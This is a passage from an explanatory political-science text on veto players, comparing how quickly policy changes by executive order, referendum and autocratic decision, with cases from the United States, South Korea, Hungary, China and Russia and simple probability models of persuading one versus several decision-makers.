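An order that goes past 7 gives the member at 7 a reason to join the president's opponents, so a president who knows that member's position will stop at 7.

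A president can also use an order to keep Congress from passing a law. If the status quo were 2, Congress would pass a bill moving policy to 5.5, and the president would sign it because 5.5 is closer than 2 to the president's preferred policy of 9. If the president first orders a move to 7, policy ends up at 7 instead, and Congress can no longer pass its bill.

The 2019 dispute over the Mexican border wall followed this pattern. Congress had given Trump much less money for the wall than he wanted, so on February 15 he declared a national emergency, which let him draw on military construction funds. Both chambers voted to end the emergency, but Trump vetoed their resolution. The House then voted 248 to 181 to override him, well short of the two-thirds needed. The emergency lasted 23 months, until President Biden ended it on his first day in office. When Congress passed the National Emergencies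 Act in 1976, it intended a simple majority of each chamber to be enough to end an emergency. But in 1983 the Supreme Court ruled that Congress cannot cancel executive decisions without passing a law, which the president can veto.

Courts can block an order that Congress cannot stop, though not always permanently. In November 2001 President George W. Bush ordered military trials for foreign terrorism suspects. *Presidential Power in the Modern Era*, the opening chapter of Howell's book, quotes a columnist who called this an "act of executive fiat". The Supreme Court ruled against the tribunals in June 2006, but that September Congress passed a law authorising a revised version.

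### Why Congress does not act first

Foster (2019), in *Intra-Party Competition and Presidential Unilateral Action*, points out a puzzle in this account. If members of Congress know that an order is coming, they should compare any bill with the order, not with the status quo. In the example, everyone knows that policy is about to move to 7. Suppose the lawsuits and lost popularity from issuing the order would be as bad for the president as policy moving half a point further from the president's ideal. The president would then prefer signing a law at 6.6 to ordering 7, and the senator at 4 would also prefer 6.6 to 7. Once an order is certain, the gridlock interval no longer explains why Congress fails to legislate.

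Congress sometimes acts first. In 1942 Roosevelt threatened to control farm prices on his own authority, and Congress gave him the power he had threatened to take. But Congress failed to pass the DREAM Act, a bill for immigrants brought to the country illegally as children. Members first proposed such a bill in 2001, and a filibuster blocked a version in 2010. In June 2012 President Obama announced DACA, a programme that protected many of these immigrants from deportation.

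Foster argues that an interest group may prefer an order it dislikes to a compromise it could accept. A compromise settles the issue for years, while an unwelcome order gives the group's allies a reason to reopen the issue once their party controls the whole government. *Anticipating unilateralism* (2020) suggests that members of Congress may also willingly hand authority to the president to avoid attacks from voters or interest groups. Both are formal models with supporting cases, so they show that such motives could produce inaction, but not how often they do.

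Others doubt that frequent orders are a sign of a strong president. Fang-Yi Chiou and Lawrence Rothenberg compared several models with the record from 1947 to 2002. According to the summary in PoliSciData's *The Elusive Search for Presidential Power*, the model that fit best was one in which presidents respond to the courts and to the parties in Congress. On that view, many orders carry out what the president's party in Congress already wants. Although an order needs only the president's signature, persuading the president alone might then achieve less than expected.

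A later president cannot always revoke a policy at once. Trump's administration announced the end of DACA in September 2017, but the Supreme Court ruled in June 2020 that officials had not given adequate reasons for ending it, and the programme continued.

### How many orders presidents sign

Trump issued 292 executive orders between January 20, 2025, and October 22, 2026, by the States United Democracy Center's count. Over eight years each, Obama issued 276 and George W. Bush 291. Trump's average of about 167 a year is the highest since Franklin Roosevelt. By mid-December 2025, he had issued more than in his whole first term, according to Pew Research Center (2025).

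The pace has since fallen. Ballotpedia's *Trump issued six executive orders in August* records that Trump signed 46 orders in January 2025 but only two in July 2026 and six that August. He signed 225 in 2025 and 67 from January to late October 2026, about a third of the earlier daily rate. A new president can change many existing policies by order, but fewer remain to be changed as the term goes on, much as Krehbiel expects for laws.

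These totals are a poor measure of how much policy changed. They omit memoranda, of which Crews counts 39 for Trump in 2025 and 42 for Biden in 2024, and they count every order equally. On September 29, 2026, Trump signed the White House order *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), which replaced the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" across the executive branch, according to Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* (2026). Another 2026 order directed new federal rules for mail ballots, a much larger change, but a group of states persuaded the courts to block the rules for the November elections.

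Officials must also carry out what the president has signed. The White House's June 2026 order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave the budget office 30 days to decide whether existing grants could pay for AI tools that detect software vulnerabilities, and the personnel office 60 days to expand a cybersecurity hiring scheme. The president could adopt the order by signing it, but carrying it out depended on several agencies and on money that Congress had already approved.

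### A task force and a bill

Trump did not need any other veto player's approval for his AI task force, the "Super Intelligence Force", which he announced in a social media post on October 4, 2026. He put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge and told the group to report to Trump and his chief of staff. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) notes that AI executives had visited the White House the week before and, according to Trump, had signed a voluntary accord to police themselves.

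A month earlier, on September 3, Senator Bernie Sanders had introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, with Representative Greg Casar as a sponsor, according to MeriTalk. All the usual veto players must agree to the bill, and Congress had not enacted it by early December.

The two measures differ greatly in size, so comparing their speed is not fair. The task force coordinates federal agencies and consults companies, religious organisations and others. In their summary *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar propose to outlaw AI that matches or exceeds human abilities across a broad range of tasks, pause advanced development until a new cabinet-level agency has set rules, and imprison violators for up to 20 years. A president cannot create a federal crime or a cabinet department by order. Unilateral action is fast when existing law already permits the measure,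 so someone who wants quick results from one official would do best to ask for such a measure.

### Nvidia's chips and access to one leader

A 2018 statute gives the executive branch broad power over exports by letting it decide which technologies companies need a licence to sell abroad. In April 2025 the Trump administration began requiring licences to sell China the H20, an AI chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier limits, and seemed unlikely to grant them.

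Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, met Trump at the White House on July 10, according to The Next Platform's *The Art Of The GPU Deal* (2025). Late on July 14, Nvidia announced that the government would grant the licences. Kurtenbach (2025) reported the approval the next morning in *Nvidia gets $5.5 billion carve-out from Trump to sell AI chips*.

A similar sequence followed for the more powerful H200. Nvidia's Jensen Huang met separately with Trump and Republican senators on December 3 (Brown, 2025). On December 8, Trump said he would let Nvidia sell the chip to "approved customers" in China, with the U.S. government taking 25 percent of the sales (Fortune, 2025).

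The meetings, the decisions and their dates are well documented, but the claim that the meetings caused the decisions is an inference, and the evidence for it is mixed. In a New York Times account reproduced by OODA Loop, two unnamed people familiar with the July meeting said that Huang had pressed Trump to restart sales, arguing that the United States was ceding the Chinese market to local rivals. Business Standard's *How Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang won over Trump* reports that insiders credited Huang with the change, while officials tied it to a trade deal over rare earth magnets. Windows Central quotes Huang as saying, "I don't think I changed his mind." Both Huang and the officials had reasons to play down his influence, since officials would rather describe a bargain with China than a favour to a company, and a chief executive gains little by boasting that he has swayed a president.

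The timing is also fairly weak evidence that conversations with Huang led to Trump's decisions. Huang had been lobbying for months, and he attended a dinner with Trump in Florida in early April, shortly before the administration imposed the restriction. His access to Trump thus preceded a decision that hurt Nvidia as well as two that helped it. The H200 announcement followed weeks of deliberation between Trump and his advisers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Wins Trump’s Approval to Sell H200 AI Chips in China* (2025), so much of the process preceded the December meeting. The case is still good evidence that a major policy can change within days once one leader has decided.

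Permission to sell did not guarantee sales. The Express Tribune (2025) noted that Beijing had urged Chinese companies to avoid American technology. The new policy could work as intended only if China's government also agreed, though no count of American veto players would include that government.

### Referendums

An executive can also go around parliament by putting a question to voters. In September 1962 President Charles de Gaulle proposed on television that the French elect their presidents directly. The constitution's amendment procedure involved parliament, but de Gaulle called a referendum under an article that did not mention amendments. The National Assembly voted out his government in protest. Voters approved the change on October 28, less than six weeks after his announcement, and the Constitutional Council ruled that it had no power to review a law the people had adopted. But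 the method is risky. De Gaulle lost another referendum in 1969 and resigned the next day.

A referendum can also slow change down, depending on who may call it. Swiss citizens can force a vote on a new law by collecting 50,000 signatures within 100 days of its publication, which makes voters an additional veto player. If they collect 100,000 signatures within 18 months, they can propose a constitutional amendment, and parliament cannot keep it off the ballot.

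*The AI Democracy Dilemma* (Altman 2026) argues that AI will make such citizen-led votes cheaper and more frequent, because it can draft proposals, help collect signatures and tailor messages to each voter. Altman imagines a European country in 2029 where an AI-run campaign does in days what used to take activists years, and voters approve mass deportations. This scenario is not evidence, and faster drafting and signature collection would not shorten the periods that a constitution sets aside for checking signatures, parliamentary debate and the campaign. In Switzerland these usually take years.

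Even a clear referendum result may need other veto players to carry it out. Britain voted to leave the European Union in June 2016 but did not leave until January 2020, because members of parliament could not agree on the terms.

### South Korea: six hours of martial law

At about 10:30 p.m. on December 3, 2024, South Korean President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law on television. The military commander he appointed then banned all political activity, including that of the National Assembly. Soldiers and police tried to keep Assembly members out of the building, and some members climbed over the fence to get in. At about 1 a.m., all 190 members who had reached the chamber voted to end martial law. At about 4:30 a.m., Yoon announced that he would comply.

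The rules for ending an emergency explain much of the difference from the American emergency of 2019, which lasted 23 months although majorities in both chambers opposed it. South Korea's constitution requires the president to lift martial law when a majority of the Assembly's 300 members demands it, and he cannot veto the demand. As Miller notes, when a majority is enough to overrule the executive, the override pivot is the middle member. Opposition parties held more than 151 seats, so Yoon could not win the vote and could only try to prevent it. He might have prevented it if the soldiers had been more determined.

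Someone who had persuaded only Yoon would have changed the policy for one night. Yoon also lost his office for acting alone. The Assembly impeached him eleven days later, the Constitutional Court removed him in April 2025, and in February 2026 a trial court sentenced him to life in prison for insurrection.

### Hungary: two-thirds majorities

Viktor Orbán rarely needed to bypass Hungary's parliament, because his allies could pass almost anything there. Changing the constitution required two-thirds of the seats, which is usually a difficult threshold to reach, but Fidesz and its small ally held that many after the 2010 election. They introduced a new constitution in March 2011 and passed it five weeks later. Mussel's *Consensus or Deadlock at the Last Gate* finds that countries with more veto players are less likely to amend their constitutions in a given legislative period, even after allowing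 for how strict the amendment rule is.

The majority also gave the government powers to act alone. In March 2020 parliament let it rule by decree, with no end date, during the coronavirus pandemic. That law lasted less than three months, but the government declared further emergencies. In 2022 parliament amended the constitution so that a war in a neighbouring country could justify a state of emergency.

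Fidesz used the same votes to protect its policies from its successors. It put the basic rules on taxes, pensions and other subjects in laws that only two-thirds of the members present can amend, and gave officials such as the chief prosecutor nine-year terms. A later government with a narrow majority would have needed Fidesz's consent to change these laws, just as Congress needs the member at 7 in Howell's model.

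The protection worked only while Fidesz could hold a third of the seats. In April 2026 Péter Magyar's Tisza party defeated Fidesz and won more than two-thirds of them. Magyar, who became prime minister in May, had promised to limit prime ministers to two terms, and he called on senior officials whom Fidesz had installed to resign. Tisza can amend the constitution without opposition votes, so the rules that Fidesz wrote to bind its successors do not restrain his government. The main check on it may be whether Tisza's members of parliament keep voting together.

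## Who must agree in an autocracy, and how fast its policy moves

About 74 percent of the world's people live in autocracies, according to V-Dem figures reported by Democracy Without Borders. Most of these states have a legislature that approves whatever the leadership sends it, so a list of formal vetoes is of little use. The people who can block policy are usually generals, senior party members or relatives of the ruler. Their power comes more from the threat to remove the ruler than from a vote.

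### Juntas and inner circles

Tsebelis (2000) mentions that army officers may be veto players in some systems. Some military governments wrote these vetoes down. In Argentina between 1976 and 1983, the army, navy and air force divided government posts among themselves, and a commission of nine officers, three from each service, reviewed new laws. In Chile, a 1974 decree required the junta's four commanders to agree unanimously on legislation. Robert Barros, in *Constitutionalism and Dictatorship* (2002), used the junta's records to argue that this rule constrained Augusto Pinochet, the army commander and president.

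Pinochet weakened the veto but never got rid of it. In July 1978 he and two of the commanders removed the third, Gustavo Leigh of the air force, who had opposed him. Science Norway's *This type of dictator is becoming more common* recounts that in 1988 Pinochet, believing he was popular, held a referendum on whether he should stay in power and lost heavily. That night he asked the other commanders for emergency powers, according to Leigh's successor, Fernando Matthei, and they refused.

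Frantz and Ezrow (2011), in *The Politics of Dictatorship*, apply Tsebelis's theory to autocracies in general. They treat the dictator as one veto player and the elite whose support the dictator needs as a second, collective one. Suppose the dictator's ideal point is 9, the elite's is 6 and the status quo is 7. The two want to move policy in opposite directions, so it stays at 7. If the dictator can replace the elite with people who also prefer 9, the elite no longer constrains the dictator and policy moves to 9.

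How easily a dictator can do this depends on where the elite comes from. In party and military regimes, members have usually risen through an organisation, and the leader can dismiss a few of them but not all. Walter Ulbricht tried to increase his power in East Germany by purging his party, but other members limited his success. A personalist ruler picks friends, relatives and followers, who owe their positions to him. Frantz and Ezrow therefore expect the largest policy swings under personalist rule and the most stability under parties and juntas.

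### What keeps a ruler's allies loyal

In *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003), Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, Alastair Smith and colleagues explain a ruler's freedom by the size of two groups. The selectorate is everyone who has a say in choosing the leader. The winning coalition is the part of the selectorate whose support the leader needs to stay in power.

Suppose a ruler depends on ten people drawn from a selectorate of 1,000. A rival invites one of the ten to change sides, but can choose a new ten after taking power. If the choice is random, the defector has a 1 percent chance of keeping a place. In a selectorate of 20, the chance would be 50 percent. Allies therefore have the most to lose by defecting, and are most loyal, when the coalition is small and the selectorate large. A small coalition is also cheap to reward. Ten million dollars gives ten people a million each, but it gives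 a coalition of a million people only ten dollars each, and they would probably gain more from a road or a school.

In this theory, no single member of the coalition is a veto player, because the ruler can find a replacement. A policy fails only if enough members object at once. Once the ruler has paid them, they may not care much about policies that don't affect their income or safety, which leaves the ruler free to set policy on many subjects.

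Frantz and Ezrow find the theory hard to test because outsiders can seldom tell who belongs to the selectorate. For example, ordinary soldiers help keep a military regime in power but rarely have any say in who leads it. Frantz and Ezrow also cite a 2008 reanalysis by Kevin Clarke and Randall Stone, who found that the statistical results no longer supported the theory once they corrected the methods. Bueno de Mesquita and his colleagues replied that year with new tests which, in their view, still supported most of it. Even without those results, it is plausible that allies who are easy to replace have little power, but the theory's numerical predictions are less certain.

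In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule*, Milan Svolik (2012) counted 303 dictators who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008. Regime insiders removed 205 of them, or about two-thirds, while popular uprisings removed about a tenth. Boix and Svolik (2009) had objected that many theories still treated dictatorship as the unconstrained rule of one person.

In Svolik's account, dictators promise to share power, but no court can make them keep the promise. Their allies can enforce it only by threatening a coup, which is dangerous for the allies too. If they would gain 4 units from a successful coup and lose 6 from a failed one, they will attempt it only if its chance of success is above 60 percent. Each time the dictator promotes a loyal officer, that chance falls. A dictator who gets it below 60 percent without provoking the allies no longer needs their consent. Svolik calls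 such a regime an established autocracy, and one whose allies can still make a credible threat a contested autocracy. In veto player terms, the allies lose their veto when a contested autocracy becomes an established one.

Regular meetings of a party committee can help both the ruler and his allies, because the allies can see what he is doing and need not stage a coup on suspicion. Policy can also be the reason for a coup. Frantz and Ezrow note that in Argentina in 1981, fellow officers removed the junta's president, Roberto Viola, because he had opened talks with union leaders and brought civilians into his cabinet. Their veto, like a court's, came after the decision, and it ended his policy as well as his presidency.

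### Measuring personalist rule

In *How Dictatorships Work*, Geddes, Wright and Frantz built an index of how far a dictator has escaped such constraints. It runs from 0 to 1 and can change from year to year. It combines eight yes-or-no questions about the leader, according to *Personalism in Dictatorships* by Escribà-Folch and Timoneda.

| The party and civilian posts | The security forces |
|---|---|
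| Does access to office depend on personal loyalty to the leader? | Does the leader personally control the security services? |
| Did the leader create a new party after taking power? | Does the leader promote loyal officers or force others to retire? |
| Does the leader control appointments to the party's executive committee? | Has the leader created a guard or paramilitary force loyal to him? |
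| Is that committee absent, or does it merely approve the leader's decisions? | Does the leader imprison or kill officers from other groups without a fair trial? |

The index combines the answers using a statistical method from educational testing, which gives more weight to the questions that best separate high scorers from low ones. Average scores rose fairly steadily between 1950 and 2010. Individual leaders tend to gain personal power quickly in their first years and more slowly after about twenty years, though the average dictator lasts less than nine. Escribà-Folch and Timoneda find that new dictators concentrate more on the security forces than on the party.

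Personalist regimes made up 23 percent of all dictatorships in 1988, according to Democracy Digest's *The new dictators*, and 40 percent by 2010, according to CNAS (2021), a Washington think tank. That is the latest figure from this count, though CNAS thinks the share has kept growing. The underlying data cover more than 200 regimes in 122 countries, according to *Ruling Party Personalism Data Set*. Each regime is assigned one type for its whole life, so the data can miss a party regime that slowly becomes personalist. Carl Henrik Knutsen, a political scientist at the University of Oslo, now classifies China as personalist, along with Russia, Belarus, North Korea, Eritrea and Nicaragua, Science Norway reports.

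Other researchers would draw up different lists. *The Personalist Penalty* (Blattman, Gehlbach and Yu, 2025) compared six measures of personalism among autocracies and found correlations of only 0.12 to 0.46 between them. The measures differ on whether they classify China under Mao Zedong as personalist. Most classify Pinochet's Chile as personalist, although its junta could refuse him. A high score therefore shows that a leader dominates the regime, but others may still have a veto.

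### Delay in one-party China

China's legislature, the National People's Congress, almost never rejects a bill, but a bill it can pass can take a long time to reach it. NPC Observer's *Scholarship Highlight: Haste and Delay in the Chinese Legislative System* (2018) summarises a study by the political scientist Rory Truex, who compared the legislature's published plans with what it enacted. The legislature missed the planned period for 48 percent of laws, and about 12 percent took more than ten years.

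Truex attributes faster passage mainly to agreement within the ruling coalition and to sudden surges of public attention that push the leadership to act. In his main case, the Food Safety Law, ministries competed for authority. They had no constitutional veto, but they could hold up a draft until someone senior enough to overrule them paid attention. In 2008 contaminated milk powder killed at least six infants and made about 300,000 children ill, and the law passed the following February.

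The study shows that lawmaking can be slow even without an opposition. It does not prove that China legislates more slowly than democracies do, because missing a deadline depends partly on how ambitious the deadline was. The study also leaves out party directives and government regulations, which Chinese leaders can use instead of laws.

Yang et al. compared 133 Chinese bills with the laws they became between 2008 and 2023. They found that bills changed more when the party leadership or the public paid attention to them, and less when responsibility was split among many agencies.

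Xi Jinping has since reduced the number of people who could obstruct him. In March 2018 the legislature voted 2,958 to 2 to abolish the two-term limit on the presidency, two weeks after the proposal became public. In October 2022 Xi began a third term as party leader and filled the other six seats on the party's top committee with his allies. A reorganisation in March 2023 moved control of finance and technology policy from the government to party commissions.

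Some policies have still moved slowly. In November 2013, a year after Xi took over, the party announced that it would work out a plan to raise the retirement age. The change was unpopular, and the legislature did not adopt it until September 13, 2024, almost eleven years later, though it considered the bill for only four days. The new ages will take fifteen years to phase in. Xi was far more powerful in 2024 than in 2013, which may have helped, but the delay looks more like the result of caution than of a rival's veto.

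Writing on China since 2022 has paid more attention to the quality of decisions than to their speed. In *Overreach* (2022), the political scientist Susan Shirk argues that both collective and personal rule have led China to go too far. Under the collective rule of Xi's predecessor, Hu Jintao, leaders let one another's agencies expand. Under Xi's personal rule, officials compete to prove their loyalty, so they exceed their instructions and hide the costs. In *Listening and Learning*, Teets finds that consultation under Xi gives the government less useful public feedback on draft policies.

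### Whether policy moves more when fewer people decide

Replacing a leader who controls policy alone should change policy more than replacing one who shares control. Ordinary changes of leader are misleading to compare, however, because countries often replace leaders when things are already going badly. *Do Leaders Matter?* (Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken, 2005) avoided this problem by studying 57 leaders who died in office of natural causes or in accidents after the Second World War, because the timing of such deaths has little to do with the state of the economy.

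Jones and Olken compared each country's average growth in the years before and after the leader's death. They looked for changes in either direction, because the death of a good leader should lower growth and the death of a bad one should raise it, so the changes could cancel out in an average. Growth changed more than it normally did in the same country. A difference of one standard deviation in the quality of leaders was associated with a difference of about 1.5 percentage points in annual growth. The effect was strong in autocracies, particularly those without parties or legislatures, but they could not detect it in democracies.

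Growth is only an indirect measure of policy, and 57 deaths are a small sample once split by regime type. Jones and Olken found that inflation changed after leaders' deaths, which suggests monetary policy was part of the explanation, but the evidence for other policies was weaker. William Easterly and Steven Pennings (2020), in *Leader Value Added*, add that growth is so erratic that it is usually impossible to tell how much any individual leader contributed. So the deaths are good evidence that unconstrained leaders matter on average, but they don't help much in predicting what a particular leader will do.

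Michaela Mattes, Brett Ashley Leeds and Royce Carroll (2015) measured policy more directly in *Leadership Turnover and Foreign Policy Change*, using shifts in countries' votes in the United Nations General Assembly between 1946 and 2008. They distinguished new leaders who relied on the same social groups as their predecessors from those who relied on different ones. Votes shifted more when the supporting groups changed, and this shift was larger in non-democracies. The finding fits selectorate theory, since it suggests that policy depends on the leader's coalition as well as on the leader. But a government can change its UN vote by sending its ambassador new instructions, so the study is evidence about decisions that need almost no implementation.

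Spending and taxes take more effort to change. Witold Henisz, who built the political constraints index, found in *Political Institutions and Policy Volatility* (2004) that both fluctuated less in countries with more checks and balances. Antonio Fatás and Ilian Mihov used his index to study 91 countries in *The Case for Restricting Fiscal Policy Discretion* (2003). After removing the changes in government spending that economic conditions could explain, they found that the rest varied less from year to year where the executive faced more constraints. They also found that annual growth was more than 0.8 percentage points lower for each percentage point of output volatility that erratic spending caused.

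These budget studies support the view that constraints make policy more stable, but they provide little evidence about differences among autocracies. Blattman and colleagues point out that a version of Henisz's index is zero for 75 percent of autocratic observations, so many party regimes and personal dictatorships get the same score.

Their own study found that average annual growth from 1961 to 2010 was 2.4 percent in democracies, 2.31 percent in autocracies with working institutions and 1.37 percent in personalist autocracies. Growth varied much more in both kinds of autocracy than in democracies. After adjusting for each country's history and earlier growth, they found a clear growth gap for personalist regimes with some measures of personalism and no gap with others.

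Blattman and colleagues also looked at policy and found no consistent link between personalist rule and market reform, trade or inflation crises. This counts against the idea that a dictator's freedom to act produces more reform. It is weaker evidence against frequent policy change, because a ruler who liberalised the economy and then reversed course could have the same average score as one who did nothing. Simison points out in *How regime adjectives affect policy in autocracies* that a turn towards dictatorship does not always bring new policy.

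### Long pauses and sudden jumps

Suppose one government raises health spending by 3 percent every year for ten years, while another leaves it unchanged for nine years and then raises it by 30 percent. Both have an average annual change of 3 percent, but budget researchers call only the second pattern punctuated. They measure it with kurtosis, a statistic that is high when most changes are tiny and a few are enormous.

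In *Budgetary Change in Authoritarian and Democratic Regimes*, Frank Baumgartner, Marcello Carammia and colleagues (2017) set out two opposing expectations about how autocracies budget. Fewer people can block an autocrat, so autocrats should be able to adjust budgets smoothly as conditions change. But they hear less from journalists, opposition parties and voters, so they may overlook a problem until it becomes a crisis. The researchers compared budgets in Brazil, Turkey, Malta and Russia during democratic and authoritarian periods. Budgets were more punctuated in the authoritarian periods, which suggests that the lack of information mattered more than the lack of vetoes.

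Kwan Nok Chan and Shuang Zhao (2016) reached a similar conclusion about Chinese budgets in *Punctuated Equilibrium and the Information Disadvantage of Authoritarianism*. Chinese budgets were more punctuated than those of the democracies they used for comparison. Within China, budgets were more punctuated in regions with fewer labour disputes, where officials presumably saw fewer signs of discontent. In a study covering 1868 to 2013, Miklós Sebők and Tamás Berki (2018) found that Hungary's budgets were more punctuated under its less democratic regimes.

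Authoritarian periods may have had more wars and economic crises, which cause large budget changes under any regime, and budgets are only one kind of policy. Still, the results are consistent across several countries. They help reconcile Truex's evidence of delay with the familiar image of the decisive autocrat, since an autocracy can be slow to take up a problem but act very quickly once its leader has decided.

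For almost three years, China's government tried to stop every Covid-19 outbreak with mass testing, quarantine and lockdowns. It relaxed some rules on November 11, 2022. Protests spread to several cities at the end of that month, and on December 7 the government dropped most of the remaining restrictions. Only about 40 percent of people over 80 had received a booster dose of vaccine. *Excess All-Cause Mortality in China After Ending the Zero COVID Policy* (Hong Xiao and colleagues, 2023) estimated 1.87 million additional deaths among people aged 30 and over in the next two months, with a range of 0.7 to 4.4 million.

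Xi had identified himself with the old policy, so officials had little reason to prepare openly for its end. This probably explains some of both the delay and the haste. But the virus had also become too infectious to contain without intolerable harm, and any government might have found a more gradual exit difficult. The protests cannot be the whole explanation either, since the policy began to change two weeks before they started.

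### Why orders travel more slowly than decisions

An autocrat can adopt a policy alone but needs many other people to carry it out. They may hide bad news, pretend to obey or wait for the ruler to lose interest. Democracies have the same problem, but their journalists, auditors and opposition members look for failures and have something to gain by exposing them.

Local officials in China can delay carrying out even Xi Jinping's orders for years. In May 2014 Xi ordered local leaders to deal with illegal villas that developers had built in the protected Qinling Mountains, near the city of Xi'an. The local government reported 202 villas and later announced that it had solved the problem. Xi had to issue six instructions before a team from Beijing took charge in July 2018. The team found 1,194 villas, and workers demolished almost all of them within months. Chinese state television told this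 story in January 2019 to show Xi defeating disobedient officials, so it had reason to make them look bad, but it also admitted that his orders had little effect for four years.

False reports can do far more harm when the ruler bases the next decision on them. During the Great Leap Forward, Mao's campaign to industrialise China rapidly, officials competed to announce record harvests. They claimed 375 million tonnes of grain for 1958, but later official figures put the harvest at about 200 million. The state took its share as if the claims were true. The famine that followed killed between 15 and 45 million people, according to Science Norway.

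More capable advisers could help a ruler avoid such errors, but Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin (2011) explain in *Dictators and Their Viziers* why many rulers do not appoint them. A capable adviser is better at judging whether a plot against the ruler would succeed. Suppose half of all plots would succeed, and that an adviser gains 10 by joining a successful plot and loses 20 by joining a failed one. An adviser who cannot tell which plots will succeed would lose 5 on average by joining one, and so stays loyal, while an adviser who can tell joins exactly those that will succeed. The ruler is therefore safer with the less capable adviser, even though the other would govern better.

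Egorov and Sonin expect weak and vulnerable dictators to make this trade most often, because they have the most to fear from plots. Frantz and Ezrow reach a similar conclusion for a different reason. They argue that advisers who depend entirely on the ruler's favour avoid reporting anything the ruler would dislike, so personalist dictators should misread foreign threats more often than juntas or party leaders do.

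Rulers who choose officials for loyalty may still not get it. In October 2025 the Chinese Communist Party expelled nine senior officers, officially for corruption and other offences. One was He Weidong, whom Xi had appointed three years earlier as a vice-chairman of the body that commands the armed forces. Rulers may also find ways to rely on fewer people, as with the AI-generated presenters on Russian television that Schneier (2026) describes in *Essays*.

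### The invasion of Ukraine

In a televised meeting on February 21, 2022, Russian President Vladimir Putin asked the members of his Security Council one by one whether Russia should recognise two breakaway regions of eastern Ukraine as independent. Sergei Naryshkin, the head of foreign intelligence, stumbled over his answer until Putin told him to speak plainly. Putin recognised the regions that evening. The next day he asked the upper chamber of parliament for the permission the constitution requires to use troops abroad, and it agreed unanimously within hours. Russian forces invaded on February 24.

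The formal decisions thus took three days, and the bodies with the formal power to refuse did not delay them. The preparations took much longer. Russia had massed troops near Ukraine in the spring of 2021 and again from that autumn, and by the end of the year American officials were warning of an invasion. Nobody outside Putin's circle knows when he made up his mind, so the adoption time could be from days to many months.

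Few people in the Russian government knew in advance of the plan to invade Ukraine. A Financial Times investigation published in February 2023 reported that even the foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, learned of the invasion only a few hours before it began. Mykhaylo Zabrodskyi, Jack Watling and colleagues found in *Preliminary Lessons in Conventional Warfighting from Russia's Invasion of Ukraine* (2022) that many senior staff officers did not know of the plan until days before the invasion, and that some units received their orders only hours in advance. Secrecy probably helped Putin avoid objections, but it also left those who had to carry out the plan almost no time to prepare or to point out its faults.

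According to Zabrodskyi and colleagues, Russia planned to defeat Ukraine in ten days and be ready to annex it by August. By early April its forces had retreated from the area around Kyiv, and the fighting went on for years. Zabrodskyi is a Ukrainian general, and the study relies heavily on Ukrainian military sources, but the retreat is not disputed.

Jacob Nyrup, also at the University of Oslo, attributes the mistake partly to bad information. He told Science Norway that Putin expected an easy victory and had received inaccurate reports from the FSB, the domestic security service, and other intelligence agencies. The reports were inaccurate, he argues, because nobody wants to give such a boss bad news. Egorov and Sonin's *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?* (2023) describes how this problem can grow over time. A ruler who represses opponents has more to fear from losing power, so he values loyalty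 more and competence less. His decisions then get worse, and the subordinates who know better cannot stop them.

But American officials, who had no reason to flatter Putin, also expected Kyiv to fall within days. Democracies have also gone to war on false information. The United States invaded Iraq in 2003 over weapons that did not exist, five months after both chambers of Congress voted to authorise force. Requiring more people to agree does not guarantee a better judgement if they all rely on the same intelligence.

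In the United States, the case for war at least went before people who could reject it, and 156 members of Congress voted against it. In Russia, the officials with the most reason to doubt the plan either did not know about it or had no safe way to object. Putin did not need their agreement to start the war, but to win it quickly he needed soldiers who were ready to fight and advisers who would tell him what to expect.

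## Persuading one person and persuading several

Simple arithmetic can illustrate how much harder it is to persuade several veto players than one ruler such as Putin. The probabilities and times used here are invented.

### The chance that everyone agrees

Suppose a campaign has the same probability *p* of winning over each veto player, and success with one doesn't change its chance with the others. The probability that all *n* agree is then *p* to the power *n*.

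| Chance of winning each player | One player | Three players | Five players |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 0.8% | 0.03% |
| 60% | 60% | 22% | 8% |
| 90% | 90% | 73% | 59% |

If a campaign has a 60 percent chance of persuading each person, it is nearly eight times as likely to persuade a sole ruler as to persuade all five veto players. At 90 percent, it is only one and a half times as likely. If AI raised the chance from 60 to 90 percent, it would narrow the gap between the two systems. But an improvement from a lower starting point could widen the gap in percentage points, which grows from 20 to 52 as the chance of persuading each person rises from 20 to 60 percent. To match a 60 percent chance with one ruler, a campaign needs about a 90 percent chance with each of five veto players.

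The number *n* should leave out absorbed veto players, who agree whenever the others do. A chamber that decides by majority needs separate treatment. If three votes out of five are enough and the campaign has a 60 percent chance with each member, it wins 68 percent of the time, more often than it would win a single person. At 40 percent per member, it wins only 32 percent of the time. In a chamber of 101 members, those chances of winning the vote become about 98 and 2 percent. Majority voting therefore helps a campaign that is likely to win the typical member and hurts one that is not.

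### Blocking a change and enacting one

An opponent of a change needs only one veto player to refuse. Suppose all five veto players would otherwise agree, and an opponent has an independent 20 percent chance of persuading each one to refuse. The chance that none of them refuses is 0.8 to the power 5, or 33 percent, so the opponent stops the change 67 percent of the time. A campaign for a change that had the same 20 percent chance of persuading each player would win over all five about once in 3,000 attempts. With a sole ruler, either campaign would succeed 20 percent of the time.

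Differences in how likely the players are to support a change matter too. If four of five players are 90 percent likely to support it and the fifth is only 10 percent likely, the chance that all five agree is below 7 percent.

### How long persuasion takes

Suppose the time needed to persuade each veto player follows an exponential distribution with an average of *T*, so the chance of success on any given day stays the same however long the campaign has lasted. Persuading a sole ruler then takes *T* on average, and persuading five players one after another takes 5*T*.

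Persuading all five players in parallel takes about 2.3*T* on average. The first agreement comes after an average of *T*/5. The second takes another *T*/4, because four players remain, and the last three take a further *T*/3, *T*/2 and *T*. The last player accounts for almost half the total. An opponent who approaches all five at once needs only *T*/5 on average to get a first refusal.

Persuasion cannot shorten fixed procedural periods, such as the gap between two readings of a bill. Suppose *T* is 60 days, a ruler can issue a decree at once, and the five veto players must complete a 90-day procedure after they agree. The decree takes 60 days on average and the law 227. If better persuasion cuts *T* to 6 days, the averages fall to 6 and 104. The law then takes 17 times as long as the decree, up from almost four times, although the difference in days shrinks. Better persuasion can therefore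 widen the relative gap in speed between the two systems even when it brings their chances of agreeing closer together.

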